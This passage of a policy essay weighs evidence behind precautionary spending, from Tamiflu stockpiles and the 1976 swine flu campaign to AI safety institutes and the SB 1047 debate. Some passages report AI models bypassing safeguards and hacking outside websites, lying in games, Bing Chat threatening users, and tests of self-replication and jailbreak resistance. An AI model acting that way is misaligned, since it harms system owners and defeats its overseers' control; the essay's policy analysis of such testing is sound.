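The department did write a business case in 2008, when it wanted to expand the stock. A Cabinet Office paper had acknowledged that no published evidence showed antivirals reduced deaths. The government's scientific advisers nevertheless recommended assuming that the drugs would cut deaths and hospital admissions by 40 to 50%. The advisers relied partly on an unpublished analysis of American insurance claims, presented at a conference in Malta in 2005.

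On those assumptions, the benefits of the whole package of drugs and vaccines far exceeded its cost. But in the model, storing antivirals for half the population added little benefit over storing them for a quarter, because the people most at risk got them first. The department kept enough for half, arguing that this targeting might fail and that the public would have more confidence if everyone who fell ill could get treatment. The first argument is reasonable, but the second could justify storing a drug whether or not it works.

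The National Audit Office found that 10 million units of the stock were written off in the four years to 2013, while 2.4 million were used. Some waste is inevitable when a drug expires before a pandemic arrives, but 6.5 million of those units, worth £74 million, were written off because the health service couldn't show that it had stored them properly.

### The unpublished trial reports

Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, concluded in 2006 that Tamiflu worked. When its reviewers began an update in 2009, somebody pointed out that the 2006 review had relied on a Roche-sponsored analysis of ten trials, eight of which were unpublished. The reviewers asked Roche for the full reports and began a long public dispute over access to them. Roche agreed in April 2013 to release the reports of all its Tamiflu trials.

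Members of Parliament also criticised the Tamiflu stockpile. In early 2014 Richard Bacon, a member of the Public Accounts Committee, said the case for a stockpile of this size was "based on judgment rather than on evidence" (South China Morning Post, *British MPs criticise millions spent stockpiling Tamiflu*).

The new Cochrane review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), came out that April. It used the reports submitted to regulators and ignored the published articles. The accompanying paper in the *British Medical Journal*, *Oseltamivir for influenza in adults and children* (2014), gives the results for Tamiflu. Adults who took it felt better 16.8 hours sooner on average. They were no less likely to go to the hospital, though the trials couldn't rule out a small difference. The drug caused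 nausea in about 1 in 28 and vomiting in 1 in 22. Taking it to prevent flu reduced the number of people who developed symptoms by 55%.

A reanalysis the next year, *Oseltamivir treatment for influenza in adults*, was more favorable. It found that 0.6% of Tamiflu patients went to the hospital, compared with 1.7% of those who took a placebo. Roche funded the reanalysis through an unrestricted grant.

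Jefferson's team included everyone in the trials, even those who turned out not to have flu, while the reanalysis focused on patients who tested positive in a laboratory. Focusing on these patients makes the effect easier to see, because a flu drug can't help someone without flu. But doctors in a pandemic will also treat people who don't have it, and Jefferson's team argued that Tamiflu itself could affect some of the tests, which would make the remaining groups unequal. The reanalysis also relied on only 31 hospital admissions, from any cause. A 2023 analysis of 15 trials with more than 6,000 patients again found no reduction in admissions, according to Hospital Healthcare Europe.

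Observational studies produced more favorable results for the drug. Roche funded an analysis that combined 78 studies of more than 29,000 patients in the 2009 pandemic. Adults who started treatment within 48 hours had half the odds of dying of those who went untreated. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Hurt and Kelly, 2016) argues that this was enough to justify storing Tamiflu for severe cases, but also explains why such studies can mislead. Doctors may choose sicker or healthier patients for treatment, and some patients die before the drug can work.

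The National Audit Office concluded that a stockpile was probably justified even on more cautious estimates of the drug's effect, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose the £560 million stock lasts seven years, and a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people in Britain comes once every 33 years on average. The stock then has about a 19% chance of being used before it expires. If each life saved is worth £2 million, the drugs need to prevent about 1,450 of the 100,000 deaths, or 1.5%, to justify their cost. No trial could have detected such a small effect, but a government could reasonably buy the drugs on the chance that it exists.

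### Trials in intensive care

That calculation assumes that the drug does no harm. In 2026 REMAP-CAP, an international trial that tests several treatments at once in very sick patients, reported that Tamiflu (oseltamivir) might increase deaths. The trial assigned 442 critically ill people with flu to five days of the drug, ten days of it, or no antiviral. UMC Utrecht's *REMAP-CAP finds oseltamivir ineffective in critically ill patients with influenza* reports that more people died within 90 days in both groups that took the drug than in the group that received no antiviral, and that the investigators stopped giving it to critically ill patients earlier than planned.

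*Leading you up the Garden Path*, a post on Trust the Evidence, a blog by researchers who wrote the Cochrane review, reports that 17 of 124 people (13.7%) died in the group without Tamiflu. In the two Tamiflu groups combined, 62 of 317 (19.6%) died. This gap is only about 1.5 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between patients, however, the investigators calculated roughly a 98% probability that the drug was harmful.

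REMAP-CAP's results also warrant caution because they had not passed peer review when announced, and doctors knew who was getting the drug. Many patients started treatment five or more days after their symptoms began, so the trial doesn't show what happens when people take Tamiflu early, as the stockpile plans intended.

Australian intensive care units were advised to pause oseltamivir for critically ill patients, according to Monash University's *REMAP-CAP Oseltamivir Results Explainer*, while British guidance still recommends it. RECOVERY, a large British trial, continues to test the drug in hospital patients. In *RECOVERY trial DMC report in response to presentation of REMAP CAP*, Sandercock (2026) told the trial's leaders that its monitoring committee had reviewed the REMAP-CAP results along with RECOVERY's own and saw "no cogent reason" to change course. The earlier randomized evidence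 on deaths in severe flu came from only 74 patients.

Hurt and Kelly argued in 2016 that a placebo trial in severe flu would be unethical because Tamiflu was already the standard treatment. Two large trials have since compared Tamiflu with no antiviral. Governments didn't need to wait for such trials before buying a first stock in 2005, when a pandemic seemed possible. But they could have funded trials during the following winters, when hospitals had many flu patients. Instead, they made such trials harder to run by recommending the drug widely before anyone had tested it in severe flu.

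### The swine flu campaign of 1976

Buying a vaccine and using it are separate decisions. The US government combined them in 1976, after a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey and killed one. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American, and Congress provided $135 million.

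Researchers gave the vaccine to several thousand volunteers that spring and measured their antibodies. This was reasonable component evidence. The hazard evidence was much weaker, and it weakened further over the following months because the virus didn't spread beyond Fort Dix. Vaccination began in October anyway, but the pandemic never came. Officials stopped vaccinating in December, after about 45 million people had received the vaccine, because some were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated.

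The spring tests could not have revealed this side effect. If 5,000 people take a vaccine and none develops the disorder, the upper limit on the risk, by the rule of three, is 60 per 100,000, or 60 times the actual rate. A larger trial or waiting would have helped. Some experts had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus appeared somewhere else. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the episode for the next administration, criticized officials for not planning points at which to reconsider.

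Waiting was risky because a fast-moving pandemic could have infected many people before clinics were ready. That risk shrank over the summer as the virus did not appear, while the possible harm to healthy people stayed the same. The argument for acting without trials is weaker when the action itself exposes millions of people to a risk than when it only builds a stockpile.

### BioWatch

BioWatch is a network of air samplers that the Department of Homeland Security began installing in American cities in 2003. Technicians collect the filters and test them for the genetic material of organisms such as the anthrax bacterium, so the program does not expose anyone to a drug. An alarm can take up to 36 hours after a release, but anthrax treatment works best before symptoms start, so even a slow warning could save lives.

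GAO reported in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information about what its BioWatch system could detect. The department had tested parts of the system in laboratories and chambers, but had never set performance requirements that would connect the results to an attack of a given size. BioWatch had raised 149 alarms by 2014, none caused by an attack. In 2014, the department canceled an automated replacement that would have cost an estimated $5.8 billion over its lifetime.

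No one can release anthrax in a city to test a sampler, but the department could have released harmless bacteria at several distances from the samplers and counted how often the system detected them. If officials knew, for example, that the system would detect 90% of releases that would expose 10,000 people and 10% of those that would expose 500, they could start to estimate its value. Without such a test, they had little idea after 12 years of operation whether it would work.

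### American vaccine rules since 2025

Vaccines for possible pandemics have usually needed only evidence of safety and an immune response. In 2007 the FDA approved a bird flu vaccine for the national stockpile even though only 45% of the volunteers who got the highest dose reached the antibody level the agency was looking for. No trial could test whether the vaccine prevented bird flu, because almost nobody was catching the disease.

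Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has since cut his department's funding for some vaccines. In May 2025 HHS canceled an award to Moderna for pandemic flu vaccines, including one against bird flu. In August it began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which carry genetic instructions for making part of a virus. Kennedy said the data showed these vaccines "fail to protect effectively" against upper respiratory infections such as COVID and flu.

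The mRNA COVID vaccines' protection against infection faded within months as the virus changed, and they caused heart inflammation in a small number of people, mostly young men. But the main purpose of a pandemic vaccine is to prevent severe illness. In Pfizer's 2020 trial of more than 43,000 participants, 162 people in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group developed COVID symptoms, and later studies found that protection against severe illness lasted longer. Supporters of mRNA vaccines also value their speed, because manufacturers can redesign one within days of learning a virus's genetic sequence, whereas growing flu vaccine in eggs takes about six months.

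HHS required less evidence for an older technology. In May 2025 it announced a program, reportedly worth $500 million, to develop vaccines from whole inactivated viruses, including one meant to work against many kinds of flu. These vaccines had been tested only in small, early human trials. Funding research at that stage is reasonable, but hard to reconcile with canceling mRNA projects on the grounds that they were not effective enough.

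HHS said that all new vaccines would need placebo-controlled safety trials before approval, which it called "a radical departure from past practices". Many new vaccines had already gone through such trials, so the effect depends largely on what counts as new, which might or might not include a vaccine updated for this year's strain. FDA said it would generally want randomized trials with clinical outcomes before approving COVID boosters for healthy people under 65, but would continue to accept antibody data for older people and those at higher risk.

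The case for more trials is strongest for low-risk people who have already had several doses or infections. They may benefit little from another dose, and antibody levels are an imperfect guide to the size of that benefit. Large enough trials can also find uncommon side effects. After doctors linked the first American rotavirus vaccine to a bowel obstruction in roughly 1 in 10,000 infants, the makers of two later rotavirus vaccines ran placebo-controlled trials with more than 60,000 infants each.

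Opponents of placebo-controlled booster trials argue that placebo groups leave people unprotected when a good vaccine already exists, and that a virus may change before the trial finishes. The number of participants needed depends on the outcome measured. If 5% of unvaccinated people would get symptoms in a season and a booster halves that risk, a trial needs about 900 people per group. If the outcome is hospitalization, with a risk of 1 in 2,000, it needs about 94,000 per group. The FDA can therefore ask for evidence on symptoms at fairly low cost, but requiring evidence on severe illness would rule out many worthwhile boosters.

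Even a large trial doesn't always satisfy regulators. In February 2026, the FDA refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, which the company had tested in about 40,000 people, because the comparison group had received a standard flu shot instead of one of the stronger ones recommended for older adults. The agency accepted the application about a week later.

Researchers can test a bird flu vaccine's safety in a placebo-controlled trial without an outbreak. A trial showing that it prevents bird flu would have to wait until the disease was spreading among people, and by then the vaccine should already be in storage.

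## What reasons did governments give for funding AI safety institutes?

In 2023, the British and American governments founded institutes to test advanced AI. No AI system had ever caused a catastrophe, and experts disagreed about whether one could, whereas officials who stockpiled smallpox drugs knew what smallpox does to people. Ministers gave several reasons for funding the institutes, some of which had little to do with catastrophe. The best reason was that hardly anyone outside the AI companies had tested the most advanced systems, so the government should pay somebody to do it.

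### Britain's first £100 million

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are AI systems that are trained on huge amounts of data and can do many different tasks. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* gave mostly industrial reasons for the funding. Ministers wanted Britain to be "globally competitive" in AI and to have "sovereign" capabilities, and they cited research suggesting that widespread use of AI could triple productivity growth. They presented safety mainly as a way to win public trust so that businesses and public services would use the technology, and the announcement didn't mention any possible catastrophe.

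In May, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When Sunak chose the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce in June, he said that "we owe it to our children and our grandchildren" to make sure AI develops safely, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. By September the taskforce was working mostly on safety, and the government had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce.

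The £100 million is a poor example of a government paying to prevent an AI catastrophe, because Sunak's government committed the money for other reasons and changed its purpose afterwards.

### The discussion papers before Bletchley

Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Officials published several discussion papers before the summit, and these contain most of the evidence of hazards used to justify the AI safety institute that followed.

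Some of the evidence concerned what existing models could do. The UK government's *Frontier AI* reported that users could often get around a model's safeguards with simple prompts, and that larger models lied more persuasively in simple games. In an online study of 1,500 people, participants who wrote with help from an opinionated model tended to adopt its opinion. More reassuringly, AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, often got stuck in loops, and no system could copy itself and survive on the internet without human help.

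The officials also admitted that nobody knew whether a chatbot would help someone make a weapon more than a web search would, because studies had not controlled for this. Researchers could find out with a trial in which they randomly give half of a group of beginners a chatbot and the other half only a search engine, then count how many in each half complete a harmless laboratory procedure.

The officials' second kind of evidence was extrapolation from trends. The computing power used to train the largest models had grown 55-million-fold in a decade, or about sixfold a year, while better algorithms had roughly halved the computing needed each year. Together, these gains were equivalent to about a twelvefold increase in computing power each year. Such trends predict fairly well how accurately a model will guess the next word of a text, but the officials acknowledged that the trends don't predict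 which dangerous skills will appear, or when.

Experts disagreed about when human-level AI might arrive. In some surveys, the typical machine learning researcher gave at least a 10% chance of it by 2035, but many others didn't expect it within 20 years. The UK government concluded that "regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research".

A companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), drew on interviews with more than 50 experts. It found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future AI, though many of the experts thought one highly unlikely. It warned that many of the people predicting that AI would soon be very capable had a commercial interest in it. It also called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and instead presented five scenarios for 2030, leaving out any that were largely benign. Leaving those out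 makes sense for finding weaknesses in a policy, but it means the scenarios can't show how likely trouble is.

Almost any new technology that someone finds alarming would meet the standard of "insufficient evidence to rule out" a risk. The rule of three showed that even 80 years without a nuclear war can't rule out a substantial annual risk of one, and advanced AI had existed for only a few years. Meeting this standard is a fair reason to investigate a technology, but not to pay for an expensive precaution.

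### An institute to "minimise surprise"

On the second day of the summit, Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave it the mission "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers wanted to make a "speculative and philosophical" discussion more "scientific and empirical".

The UK government funded its AI Safety Institute partly because AI companies were doing most of the testing themselves, and outsiders couldn't verify the results. Rishi Sunak had said in a speech the week before the institute's launch that companies should not be "marking their own homework". Some tests also require secret knowledge about weapons, which only governments have. The institute would test whether models could help people do harm, how they affected society, how well their safeguards worked, and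 whether humans might lose control of them. It would not act as a regulator, certify any model as safe, or decide whether a company could release one.

The reasons that British ministers and officials gave in 2023 fall into seven kinds:

| Reason | British example | What it shows about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial advantage | Britain should be "globally competitive" in AI | Nothing |
| Public trust | People will use AI more if they trust it | Nothing |
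| Expert warnings | Some experts fear a permanent loss of control | That informed people take it seriously, though others don't |
| Measured capabilities | Simple prompts defeat safeguards | That one obstacle to misuse is weak |
| Extrapolated trends | Computing for training grows about sixfold a year | That future models will probably be more capable |
| National security | Some tests need secret knowledge about weapons | Why a government should run the tests, but not how likely an attack is |
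| Missing evidence | Outsiders can't verify companies' tests | Nothing yet |

None of these British papers gives a probability of catastrophe or a cost-benefit analysis of the institute. One of them, excerpted in Job Market Monitor's *AI capabilities and risks in UK* (2023), ranked risks up to 2025 in words rather than numbers, and listed digital risks such as cyberattacks and fraud as "most likely to manifest". The Department of Homeland Security could not estimate the chance of a terrorist attack either, but it calculated how much its identity cards would have to lower that chance to justify their cost.

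The founding document also set no measure of success. It promised to continue the taskforce's 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money, which it could do without having achieved anything.

Progress towards the goal to "minimise surprise" would be fairly easy to measure. Before testing each new model, the institute could publish a range for each score and be 90% sure that the result would fall inside it. If its forecasts were good, about nine in ten results would fall inside their ranges, and the ranges would narrow as the institute learned more.

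### When information is worth buying

Unlike the other six arguments, the missing-evidence argument can justify spending before anyone has established that the hazard is real. Economists call the reasoning behind it the *value of information*. A test is worth paying for if its result might change a decision and the better decision is worth more than the test costs.

Suppose a government is considering a safeguard that costs £2 billion. The safeguard will prevent £10 billion of damage if a certain AI hazard is real, and do nothing if it isn't. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the hazard is real. The expected benefit is then £1 billion, half the cost, so they shouldn't buy the safeguard unless they become at least 20% sure that the hazard is real.

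Now suppose an institute can test for the hazard first. The test raises an alarm 80% of the time if the hazard is real, and 10% of the time if it isn't.

1. The chance of a correct alarm is 10% × 80%, or 8%.
2. The chance of a false alarm is 90% × 10%, or 9%.
3. After an alarm, the chance that the hazard is real is therefore 8 in 17, or 47%, which is high enough to buy the safeguard.
4. The government has an 8% chance of gaining £8 billion (the damage prevented minus the safeguard's cost) and a 9% chance of wasting £2 billion. On average it gains £460 million.

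The test is worth up to £460 million, even though the hazard is probably not real and the safeguard isn't yet worth buying. In general, if officials act on the result, the test is worth

$$V=ps(B-C)-(1-p)fC-\max(0,\,pB-C)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the hazard is real, $s$ and $f$ are the chances of an alarm when it is and isn't, $B$ is the damage prevented and $C$ is the safeguard's cost. The last term is what the government could expect to gain without the test. If the result wouldn't change the decision, the test is worth nothing.

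| Chance that the hazard is real | Decision without the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Don't buy | £0 |
| 5% | Don't buy | £130 million |
| 10% | Don't buy | £460 million |
| 20% | Either | £1,120 million |
| 50% | Buy | £100 million |
| 60% | Buy | £0 |

If the institute costs £100 million, it is worth funding when the chance of the hazard is between about 4.5% and 50%. At 1%, the hazard is too unlikely to justify the safeguard even after an alarm, and at 60%, officials should buy the safeguard even if the test finds nothing.

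The British officials were therefore wrong to call for research "regardless of likelihood". Research also has a probability threshold, although it can be much lower than the safeguard's. The quality of the test also matters. If it raised false alarms 60% of the time, an alarm would increase the chance from 10% to only 13%, and the test would be worthless.

The example also assumes that waiting for the result does no harm. If the damage might come first, waiting is risky, and that risk is one of the main issues in the dispute over when to regulate AI.

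### From safety to security

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that replaced Sunak's, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name "better reflects" its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also got a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. In the UK government's release announcing this, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers still combined security with industrial advantage by including an agreement with Anthropic on using AI to help the economy grow.

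The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. But Kyle said its work "won't change", according to TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. That was true of its work on weapons and cyberattacks, which had been priorities from the start, but the 2023 plan had also promised to test for bias.

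In July 2026 the UK government moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office as part of a plan to abolish the technology ministry (MLex, *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry*, 2026). The institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", which is still close to the 2023 argument that evidence was missing.

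The institute received another £120 million in the October 2026 Budget. The government argued in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) that AI would bring economic benefits only if public services and businesses could withstand "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The Budget also included £165 million for AI and biosecurity and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

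By then the government had better evidence of the hazard than in 2023. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had been involved in security incidents during testing, and that one OpenAI model bypassed its safeguards in training and hacked an Australian government website. Two days before the funding announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

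These incidents show that models can break into outside systems when their developers don't want them to, which officials in 2023 could only predict. The incidents are much weaker evidence about how likely AI is to kill many people.

### The American institute

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It described AI as having the potential for "promise and peril", and listed dangers including fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write guidelines for testing AI. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* recounts that the White House then announced an AI Safety Institute within NIST. The institute's leaders argued that safety would create trust, which would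 lead to wider use and more innovation. British ministers had made a similar argument in April 2023.

President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. That June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that "censorship and regulations" had been imposed in the name of national security. The new center would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would also assess foreign AI systems.

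"Demonstrable" is an odd standard of evidence for a body that runs tests, because often nobody can demonstrate a risk until someone has tested for it. In the example above, a government that insisted on being 20% sure before paying for a test would turn it down when the chance was 10%, even though the test would then be worth £460 million.

The American center, CAISI, has had a small budget. It received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 through 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress gave the Nunn-Lugar program about 28 times as much in fiscal year 2026. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would provide $20 million a year.

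Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center really needs about $100 million. He proposed that amount in an amendment but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the center would need. At a hearing in July, he cited OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as a sign that the work was urgent. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the center needed money to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry. These are sensible arguments for a bigger budget, but they don't include an estimate of what the testing is worth.

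### Canada, Japan, Singapore and the European Union

Canada, Japan, Singapore and the European Union took part in the Bletchley session on testing, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Each set up or designated its own AI safety body in 2024.

Canada promised C$50 million over five years, mainly for AI safety research. Japan put its institute inside a public agency for information technology and asked it to develop testing methods and standards so that companies could use AI with more confidence. Singapore chose its Digital Trust Centre, a university center founded in 2022 before ChatGPT's release, to serve as its institute. These governments mostly cited the need for public trust and the lack of evidence as their reasons for funding.

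The EU AI Office is a regulator that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models and can demand documents from companies. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it published an impact assessment that included estimated compliance costs. But lawmakers added the rules for general-purpose models later, so the assessment didn't cover the office's main job.

### What the tests have found

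Britain's AI Safety Institute reported in early 2024 that it had hired 23 technical researchers. It was already testing models before their release. That May it published results for five unnamed models, all of which had safeguards that were easy to bypass with prompts. The models could solve hacking problems meant for high school students but struggled with university-level ones.

In December 2025 the institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covered two years of tests. By then, models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024, and one model had completed tasks that normally require an expert with ten years of experience. The institute also tested skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet, and the best models' success rate rose from about 5% to 60% in two years.

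These results are hazard evidence, and much better than the evidence of 2023, because the same organization gave similar tasks to successive models and could measure how fast the models improved. But each test covers only one step toward a catastrophe. An attacker who gets expert help with hacking still needs a target, a motive and some luck, and the tests don't measure how often all of these occur together.

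The institute also tests safeguards, which provides component evidence. It found ways around the safeguards of every system it examined. Its testers took about 10 minutes to find a method that worked on a wide range of harmful requests for one model, and more than seven hours for another model released six months later. The safeguards had improved a great deal, though a determined attacker could still spend a day trying to get around them.

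Company reports show that the tests still find problems. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American one. The number of vulnerabilities found, like the number of missiles destroyed under Nunn-Lugar, measures output. It doesn't show what difference the tests made, because the companies might have found the same flaws without help.

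Researchers could check this by having the company and the institute test the same model separately. If the company finds 30 flaws, the institute finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists, the institute has added 8. The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws remain, as it does for undiscovered asteroids. The company found 12 of the institute's 20 flaws, or 60%, so its 30 flaws are probably about 60% of the total, which would then be 50. The two teams together found 38, leaving about 12. (The real number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easiest flaws.)

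There is no evidence on whether the institutes' work has made a catastrophe less likely, and nobody should expect such evidence, for the same reasons that apply to asteroids and reactors.

### Voluntary access, narrow tests and changing aims

The British institute can test an unreleased model only if the company agrees. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet given it access to models before release. Cooperation later improved, and companies may be more open under a voluntary arrangement than they would be with a regulator. But a company can still refuse, allow too little time or release the model whatever the testers find. The government also has reasons to stay on good terms with the companies. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive free use of OpenAI and Anthropic models worth up to £200 million, according to HM Treasury.

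Critics also argue that the tests are too narrow. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, warned in 2024 that testing a model in isolation reveals little about the harm it may do once people build it into products. The UK government had conceded at the start that tests might not reveal the limits of a model's abilities.

A test that finds a dangerous ability is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Suppose testers make 1,000 random attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 successes in a million attempts. Attackers would probably succeed more often, because they don't choose their attempts at random.

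Other critics object to the changes in the institute's aims. The AI Now Institute, a research group, argued in its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that the British government was turning toward using AI in defense, even though AI systems have security flaws that could themselves threaten national security. Frequent changes also make the institute harder to evaluate. If it stops measuring bias, for example, nobody can use its tests to find out whether models have become less biased since 2023.

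In the United States, the more serious problem is that officials may ignore the results. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and that the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments in June. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the government restricted them, but its findings apparently had little influence on that decision. In the earlier example, the test was worth £460 million because officials would act on an alarm. If the chance of that were only one in five, the test would be worth £92 million, less than the institute's £100 million cost.

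## How much evidence should come before rules on AI?

A government can pay an institute to test AI models without making any company change what it does. Binding rules, however, cost companies money and may keep useful products from the public, so many people want more evidence before governments adopt such rules. The best-known participants in this debate disagree about whether laboratory tests, trends and expert judgment are enough evidence, and for which rules, but they don't ask for randomized trials.

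### The SB 1047 veto

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill about AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and pay for a yearly audit. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or a similar disaster.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) wrote that California might well need its own law, but that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He also agreed with the bill's author that the state couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. So he was asking for better evidence about the hazard, not for proof that the bill would prevent a disaster.

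Newsom's most specific objection was that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. A small, specialized model could be more dangerous than a large one, while the bill would impose strict standards on a large model even when it did harmless work. Researchers could test this on models of many sizes. But Newsom didn't say what result would have persuaded him to sign, which makes his standard hard to meet.

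Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged a veto. In a letter quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. That was true, but the same could be said of any catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, rejected any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis. In a press release from California Senate District 11, he said that leading AI experts had helped write it. Their help shows that informed people took the danger seriously, but it isn't evidence of the danger itself.

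### What counts as evidence

Governor Newsom asked three academics to lead a study of how California should govern AI. The study produced Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The report acknowledges that medicine often relies on randomized trials, but argues that the science of AI is too immature for policymakers to insist on one method. It accepts evidence from observed harms, historical comparisons, modeling, simulations and adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

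AI policy could meet this broader standard, but some of the evidence the standard allows, such as simulations, is weak. The Pentagon's forecasts of lives saved by fallout shelters came from simulations that depended on guesses about how people would behave.

Bommasani and colleagues favor measures that would produce more evidence, without endorsing or opposing any bill. These measures include making companies publish their safety practices and test results, protecting employees who report dangers, and collecting reports of harm after a model's release. They also want legal protection for outside testers, because testers need to try to defeat a model's safeguards and many companies' terms of service forbid this.

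Supporters of evidence-based AI policy often ask about *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. Suppose 20 of 100 beginners complete a difficult laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 26 of 100 complete it with a chatbot. The chatbot adds 6 percentage points. Measuring this difference is a sensible way to avoid blaming AI for dangers that existed before it.

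Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks. That standard is too strict for rules about future models, because nobody can measure how much risk a model adds before it exists. If lawmakers wait for that measurement before drafting a law, the model may have been on sale for years before the law takes effect.

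### Are extinction probabilities any use?

Some advocates of stricter rules cite estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these estimates. A forecaster could justify a probability by counting similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. A forecaster could also use a reliable theory, as astronomers do for asteroids, but nobody has an equivalent for AI.

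That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said practically zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

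Track records can't easily settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the accurate forecaster would score better.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. They also claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader objected that, given the uncertainty, governments should also want policies that help if the risk is high. This is a good objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. Narayanan and Kapoor's better argument is that whoever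 wants to limit other people's freedom bears the burden of proof.

The disagreement over extinction risk matters more for some policies than for others. If a measure is worthwhile even at an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the median expert and the median superforecaster should both support it. If it is worthwhile only above 2%, they should disagree, and no available evidence can settle the argument. Governments can justify rules against large cyberattacks without estimating extinction risk.

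### Biased evidence

Casper and colleagues argue that a government that looks only at existing evidence will systematically miss some dangers. Companies decide what to disclose. After its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, for instance, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and many depend on the industry for money. Hiscott's *Smokescreen* (2025) cites a study of a few leading universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their funding.

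Another of Casper and colleagues' examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes can't rule out a failure rate as high as 28% per flight. But Challenger is an awkward example for anyone who wants to act before there is evidence, because engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, and managers overruled their warning against launching in the cold.

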